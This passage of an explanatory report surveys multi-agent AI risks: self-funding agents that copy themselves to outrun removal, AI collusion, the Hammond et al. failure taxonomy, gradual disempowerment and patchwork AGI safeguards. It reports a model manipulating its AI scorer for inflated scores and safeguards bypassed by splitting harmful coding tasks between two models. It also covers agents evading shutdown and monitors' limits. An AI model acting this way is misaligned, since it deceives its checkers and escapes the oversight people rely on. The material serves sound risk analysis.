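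*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to make decisions from its ability to keep running against an administrator's wishes. A wallet provides neither ability, and the operator can still shut down the server. AI systems can also use ordinary payment services instead of a wallet. An agent running on a sealed processor still needs electricity and a host.

### What full independence would require

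Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. No agent has reached the last.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools at a sponsor's expense | End the program or withdraw its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Shut down the server it runs on |
| 3 | Rent new servers and copy itself to them | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
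| 4 | Also change its own methods and code when conditions change | No single party can |

At level 2, an agent's expected income must at least cover the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from over 2,000 blog posts, and a model whose developer puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour. At that rate, a week of continuous operation would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. They also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Current agents are probably better, but they also have to compete with other people's agents for the same work.

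Level 3 depends on whether an agent copies itself faster than hosts remove the copies, as with a computer worm. If each copy makes a new one every 10 days on average and hosts remove copies after 8 days, each copy leaves 0.8 successors and the line dies out. If removal takes 12 days, each copy leaves 1.2 successors and the line grows as long as there is money to pay for servers.

Self-funding agents are still mostly hypothetical. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, places agents funded by blockchain revenue among the least explored designs and lists their legal framework as an open problem. According to Qu and colleagues, most existing attempts rely on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's policy can end their income.

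### The case for and against them

People who build these agents mainly want protection from other people. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that investors trust an agent with its own keys because no human can suddenly sell its holdings. Others valued protection from censorship, or an agent that would carry out a group's policy after its founders had left. These are real problems, but the interviews show only what builders hope for. Most participants came from the blockchain industry, and several ran companies that sell the infrastructure these agents need.

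The main objection to a sealed processor is that it keeps out anyone who could repair the agent as well as thieves. It guarantees that the published program runs unaltered, but the agent can still make bad decisions, and a prompt injection can redirect it without changing its code. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) makes a similar point about blockchains, which can provide payments, lasting identifiers and records that others can check, but do not prevent prompt injection or settle who is legally responsible. An agent that needs income might also find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. Training can make it less likely to act on this, but Qu and colleagues do not expect training to be a complete safeguard.

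They reply to several arguments that such agents will never matter. One is that cloud companies and governments will block the agents. They answer that central control affects how common the agents are, not whether they exist, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This is true, but it concedes that central control can limit the number of agents, which matters a lot. If hosts remove copies quickly enough, each line of agents dies out, and a handful of short-lived agents would be a much smaller problem than a growing population.

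Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, as companies have, to deal with harm that has already happened. A victim could sue the agent, and a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance. But its creators could then use that status to avoid liability themselves. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while anyone who substantially enabled or profited from it remains liable.

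Freezing an agent's funds may be difficult, because reportedly nobody can disable its wallet within the cryptocurrency's own system. A court would have to act against a business the agent depends on, such as an exchange or a server company. Finding a liable person may be easier at first. Developers who want a profit will probably share a wallet with their agents or take a cut of the earnings, and those payments leave a trail.

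### Standards in late 2026

Standards bodies have many proposals for identifying agents and recording delegation, but few finished standards. The IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth in 2025 to standardise signed requests from automated clients. Komaitis and Chowdhury also mention an IETF draft that would bind an agent's identity to its owner's authorisation across several agents. In August 2026, a request for reviewers of a draft on "chain of custody" for delegation appeared on a W3C mailing list. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

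CADE's *W3C Technical Architecture Group publishes draft Group Note on web user agents* reports that W3C's architecture group published draft guidance in November 2025 on the duties of browsers and other software that acts for users. Le Hegaret, of W3C's staff, developed the theme in a paper for W3C's annual meeting in October 2026, with a session on the 29th. He argues that browsers and agents must work together while properly handling consent, delegation, privacy and liability. He makes early recommendations for W3C's security and privacy groups and asks for feedback, so the paper does not commit browser makers or AI companies to anything.

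Smaller W3C efforts are at an even earlier stage. W3C's *Proposed Group* invites support for a group that would let websites publish machine-readable rules for agents. It notes that robots.txt files cover crawling, but not what agents do on a site or when a human must confirm an action. The group needed five supporters to start. W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on digital credentials, records a demonstration of a system for agent identity and delegation built on MCP, as well as the participants' decision to ban bots from their mailing list.

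In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agents' security and identity. NIST standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently from finance, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and having a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from a model's reach, or from harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale. A model counts as having these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also classify a model this way for other reasons, including its autonomy, tools and number of users. The developer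 must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

Harm from interaction does not depend on any one model's capabilities, so these duties fit it unevenly:

| Harm | Do the systemic-risk duties reach it? |
|---|---|
| A bad update to one very large model disrupts thousands of clinics | Probably, because the harm comes from that model's reach |
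| Pricing agents on several large models keep prices high | In part, because each developer can test its own model but none sees the market |
| Many agents on small models move demand to the same hour | Probably not, because each model is below the threshold |
| A fixed trading rule sets off a crash | No, because no general-purpose model is involved |

The best argument that the Act does cover interaction comes from its recitals and the code of practice that helps developers comply. The recitals mention chain reactions that could affect a whole city or sector. The code lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a source of risk. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider other agents, but it has no way to inspect those that strangers have built on other models. Nobody has a duty under these provisions to monitor the whole network, though competition,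 energy and financial regulators may cover some of that gap within their own fields.

Another part of the Act requires AI systems to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. According to Le Hegaret, this requirement has applied since August 2026. Nadia could learn from such a mark that a machine wrote the complaint, but not whose machine it was.

### The objection that identification restores central control

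Whoever issues and checks identities can decide who takes part. A large company could make its identity system reject competitors' agents. Requiring agents to disclose a verified identity would also exclude almost all of them at present, since very few of the legitimate agents that Arkose observed had done so. Anonymity also has uses. For example, a whistleblower's agent may need to send documents to a journalist without revealing the whistleblower's identity to their employer.

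One option is to trace agents only after they cause harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to do this without universal registration. An investigator places a "canary", a distinctive phrase or idea, in text that the unknown agent will read. The company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the account. Simple phrases worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing, and agents that filtered them out did their tasks worse. The method preserves everyday anonymity, but it relies on the companies that run agents to keep records and cooperate. It would probably work well where two companies produce most of the traffic, but badly for an agent that runs an open model on its owner's computer.

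Several issuers could also share the power and reveal as little as possible. A credential could show that a real person is responsible for an agent without naming that person. Chan and colleagues also point to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which has pushed large messaging services to work with competitors, though it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents. These measures would limit what each issuer can see and whom it can exclude, but websites would still have to choose which issuers to trust.

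One party can also disrupt everyone else when a system leaves out verification. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks originally accepted any network's claim to know a route. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally cut it off worldwide. Engineers have since designed a version that verifies such claims, but networks have adopted it slowly because each gains little until most others have switched.

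How much identification an agent must provide can also depend on what it is trying to do. Nadia's marketplace could let any agent browse and compare prices, and require a verified owner only for requests to remove someone else's listing. Under that rule, Pete's agent would have needed a few more minutes to get its first request accepted. A woman trying to remove private photographs posted by a stalker would face the same requirement, and she would have to trust the intermediary to keep her name from him.

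## Whether many interacting systems are safer than a few powerful ones

Identity checks, permissions and logs can make a network of agents safer, but whether the world is better off with such a network is a separate question. People who discuss it often confuse two comparisons. The first is between connecting a given set of AI systems and keeping them apart. For example, Elm Clinic could let its email agent and its records agent exchange messages, or it could have a receptionist carry information between them. The second is between a plural world, in which many owners run systems of limited power, and a concentrated one, in which a few very powerful systems do the same work. Each clinic in the country could run its own agent, or they could all rely on one system that handles every booking and every patient's records.

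Comparing connected systems with isolated ones reveals little about how they compare with a single large system. Connecting clinics' agents adds a risk, for example, because a worm that spreads through messages can then pass between them. But a single national system wouldn't necessarily be safer, because an attacker who took it over would get every clinic's records at once.

### Bounded services instead of one general agent

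Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very advanced AI could consist of many limited systems. He was responding to a scenario that AI safety researchers often discussed at the time, in which a single agent with general abilities improves itself until nobody can control it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value AI for the tasks it does, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single task needs every ability.
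2. Many task-specific systems, together with services that develop new ones, could do everything a general agent could.
3. Developers can test and restrict such systems more easily than an agent that rewrites itself.
4. People can therefore get the benefits of general AI without building a general agent.

Translation is his main example of a bounded service. A translation system may require a lot of knowledge about chemistry, history and human motives, but it only takes in one text and returns another. It doesn't need long-term plans, and its developers can test it thoroughly before release.

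The first premise is the weakest, because an owner who wants an agent to make as much money as possible has a practical use for open-ended goals. Drexler describes money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem. He also expects that somebody will build a general agent unless others prevent it. His more modest claim is that people would by then have very capable services to help them contain it.

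Today's AI products only partly fit the model. Elm Clinic's email, records and letter agents are separate services, but all three may run on the same general-purpose language model with different instructions and permissions. That language model can do far more than write letters. A prompt injection can override the letter agent's instructions, so its permissions are the only firm limit on what it does.

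Drexler's model also describes how AI systems divide up work, not who owns them, and he considers it compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. His account of learning, however, suggests strong centralisation. A company that pools the experience of 10,000 self-driving cars gathers data 10,000 times as fast as from one car and can spread the cost of training over all of them. This favours a few large developers, even if they sell thousands of bounded products.

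### Rivals that check each other

Many separate systems could also check each other's work. One might propose a design and several others might look for flaws in it, so people would not have to trust any single system. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile and lists the conditions that help or hinder it.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
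|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Decisions | They recur, and everyone sees them | Each happens once, mostly unseen |
| Shared knowledge | All of them know these facts | They lack much of this knowledge |

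A designer who controls a panel of AI advisers can create the conditions in the right-hand column by using different systems, giving each one only the information it needs, and starting each question with no memory of the last. Nobody has that control in an open network. Clinics' pricing agents deal with each other repeatedly, remember what happened and see each other's prices, and many may run on the same model. The pricing experiments support Drexler's list, since hiding rivals' prices and mixing different kinds of seller both tended to lower prices. An ordinary online market therefore provides several of the conditions that make collusion easier.

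The system under review may also manipulate its checker. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate such models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible on a scale of 0 to 10, without telling it to manipulate the scorer. It tried to do so in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, but never when told that the scorer was a person. The manipulation obtained scores of 1,000.

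### A balance of power

Rivals might also stop any one system from seizing control. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, a 2022 post by researchers at Charles University in Prague, uses "AI ecosystem" only for cases where no single agent has enough power to take over, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning.

Such a balance requires the members to stay about equally powerful. Suppose ten systems each control a tenth of the available computing power. One of them doubles its computing power every four months, while the others take six months. Its computing power relative to each rival doubles every year, and after a little over three years it controls half the total. Six of the ten could also form a majority at the start by acting together.

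A balance of power does little to prevent harm that one owner can cause alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is capable enough to help its owner release a dangerous virus, and that each owner has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year. With one owner, the annual risk is 0.1%. With 1,000 owners who act independently, the annual risk that at least one does so is 63%. Drexler accepts that AI services could make malicious people more dangerous, but expects they could also help others detect and resist attacks. Having many owners is safer in this case only if defences improve enough to offset the larger number of possible attackers.

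Having many systems helps most against ordinary local failures, such as one clinic's agent breaking down. But models from different companies make correlated errors, so using several suppliers gives less protection than it would if their models failed independently.

### Harm that appears only between systems

Hammond and colleagues, a group of 44 researchers, concentrate on the comparison between connected and isolated systems. They exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and sort the rest into three failure modes:

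- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse than one they could all have preferred.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

In one test of miscoordination, two driving models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned the US convention of moving to the right, and the other had learned to move to the left, which the researchers describe as the Indian convention. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model had learned its rule correctly, so testing either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

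Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples here are invented.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and cannot or will not share them | Two clinics can't agree a fee because neither agent believes the other's stated costs |
| Network effects | A small change to one agent or link alters the whole group | One taxi agent changes its map supplier, and patients at ten clinics arrive late |
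| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices reward bad behaviour | Owners prefer the booking agent that exaggerates how ill they are |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two agents keep outbidding each other for the last appointment |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or hold rigidly to threats | A clinic won't reserve a time because the patient's agent can't prove it will pay |
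| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several agents each do a harmless step of a cyberattack |
| Multi-agent security | Connections give attackers new routes | A hostile email reaches patient records through the email agent |

Their main practical complaint, in February 2025, was that developers tested AI systems in isolation although the systems would soon interact. They cited an experiment that divided harmful tasks between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and a weaker model whose safeguards the experimenters had bypassed. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time at writing code with security flaws, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time. A developer who tested only Claude 3 Opus would have underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

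Separate tests can therefore miss serious problems, but in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, they predicted fairly well which groups would spread errors most.

Hammond and colleagues don't establish that connecting AI systems makes them more dangerous overall. They acknowledge that they leave out almost all the benefits, such as greater robustness and help with cooperation. They also expect better communication to reduce miscoordination, though more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

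### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seized power. Jan Kulveit was also a founding member of the Prague group. The argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy.
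2. These institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers.
3. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, this dependence shrinks, and people lose much of their influence.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can, for instance, spend the money on lobbying for rules that help them replace more.
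5. People may eventually be unable to influence important decisions, or even to meet their basic needs, with no way to reverse the change.

Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show how much the economy now depends on people's work and preferences.

Competition pushes organisations to reduce human control over their AI agents. Suppose one clinic has staff approve every decision its agent makes, while a rival lets its agent decide alone. The rival answers at night and charges less, so patients switch to it. The first clinic must drop the approvals or lose its patients, although neither clinic set out to reduce people's control over healthcare.

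People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people direct 90% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct the other 10%. If human-directed spending grows by 2% a year and AI-directed spending by 20%, people have nearly 50% more to spend after 20 years, but their share of the total has fallen to 26%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people also struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

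The argument assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work and that institutions will let it. Drexler expects less pressure to hand over the most important decisions, so he thinks senior decision-makers will keep their authority. He argues that speed is often critical in tactical choices but quality matters more in strategy, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He may be right about a company's chief executive, but that offers little protection to other staff. A chief executive who always picks the first option on an AI system's list also has less control in practice than on paper.

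*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Progress might slow if mass unemployment reduced spending or led voters to restrict data centres. Kulveit and colleagues in effect reply that people may organise too slowly, because each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist. There would also be no obvious moment to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional process with no single agent or defining event behind it.

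Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to communicate with each other, since isolated systems could replace workers too. It is mainly relevant to the choice between spreading control of AI among many owners and concentrating it in a few, and it weakens the case for spreading it. Competition makes it harder for any one owner to keep people involved. A dominant company would face less of this pressure, but people would then depend on its goodwill.

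### A general intelligence made of narrower agents

The choice between many limited systems and one powerful one would be less clear if the limited systems could become a powerful one by working together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this "patchwork AGI".

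In one example, no single agent can write a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends, then combines the results. Cost is a reason to divide work this way, since a specialist is often good enough for the task and much cheaper than a leading model. Protocols such as MCP and A2A make specialists easier to find and combine.

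An invented example shows how much depends on coordination. A job has ten steps, each needing a different skill. Ten agents each do one kind of step correctly 95% of the time and the other kinds only 20% of the time. An agent working alone would complete the job about once in two million attempts.

| Steps that go to the right specialist | How often the group completes the job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
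| 90% | 26% |
| 98% | 51% |
| 100% | 60% |

Better coordination can raise a group's success rate from 11% to 51% without changing the agents. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model, and notes that tests of individual agents would not detect the change. The agents' abilities still matter in that model, because crude agents can sustain the roles of coder and reviewer but not those of a whole organisation.

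Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs that a patchwork AGI is forming. The clearest would be a network that routinely solved problems none of its members could solve alone, across many subjects. Others include a rapid rise in the difficulty of the tasks groups complete, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. There might be no clear moment when AGI arrives, so observers would need to follow trends.

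There is no evidence yet of a patchwork AGI, and Tomašev and colleagues say that their proposals are for a future network. They argued partly that no single model came close to general ability, and noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since then, which makes it more likely that general ability will appear in one model first, but specialist models could remain cheaper for most work.

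### Safeguards for a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. The market would have controlled connections to the internet and to real money. Other measures include:

- Agents would leave a deposit before taking on high-risk tasks, and lose it if they behaved maliciously or negligently.
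- An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee, because it would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.
- Automatic circuit breakers would first slow down the most active agents and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity.
- Monitors would keep some of their alarm thresholds secret, since agents could learn to stay just below a known limit.

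They argue that such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could observe and restrict the transactions between agents instead of working out what is happening inside one opaque model. This is plausible for a market that somebody designs and supervises, but much less so for an open web, where no one sees all the transactions and agents can leave a market to avoid its rules.

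The layers would have to fail independently, which is unlikely if the agents, the monitors and the AI judges that assess completed work all run on similar models. The scheme also needs some central enforcement, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture it.

### The case that interaction adds little

Some sceptics think the attention to networks is a distraction. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* argues that a separate alignment problem arises wherever two systems with different goals meet, such as a developer and an AI, or a company and a government, and that these problems may affect each other strongly. One reader replied in a comment that the problem between developers and one AI was "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any of the others. On this view, if developers can't control the most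 capable system, the connections between weaker ones hardly matter.

The comment dates from 2022, but more recent evidence supports parts of the sceptical case. Most recorded agent visits in 2026 were to product and search pages, typically on behalf of one person, and there is little evidence of agents dealing with strangers' agents. Hammond and colleagues themselves describe groups of advanced agents as rare. Their most striking example of a combined ability needed a highly capable model to do the difficult parts. A million weak agents might be able to flood a website with requests but not necessarily to design a new weapon.

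The traffic figures are a weaker argument than they appear, because the amount of interaction can change quickly. Moltbook went from one post to thousands a day within four days. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, as when the heating agents all chose the same cheap hour just by reading the same prices.

The argument about single capable models is stronger, but it depends on what happens after developers learn to control them. Sceptics can hope that a controlled, very capable AI would help people solve the remaining problems. Hammond and colleagues reply that agents that each do what their owners want can still cause a disaster together if the owners' interests conflict. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not stop gradual disempowerment. For example, the agent at the clinic that dropped its human approvals was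 following its instructions.
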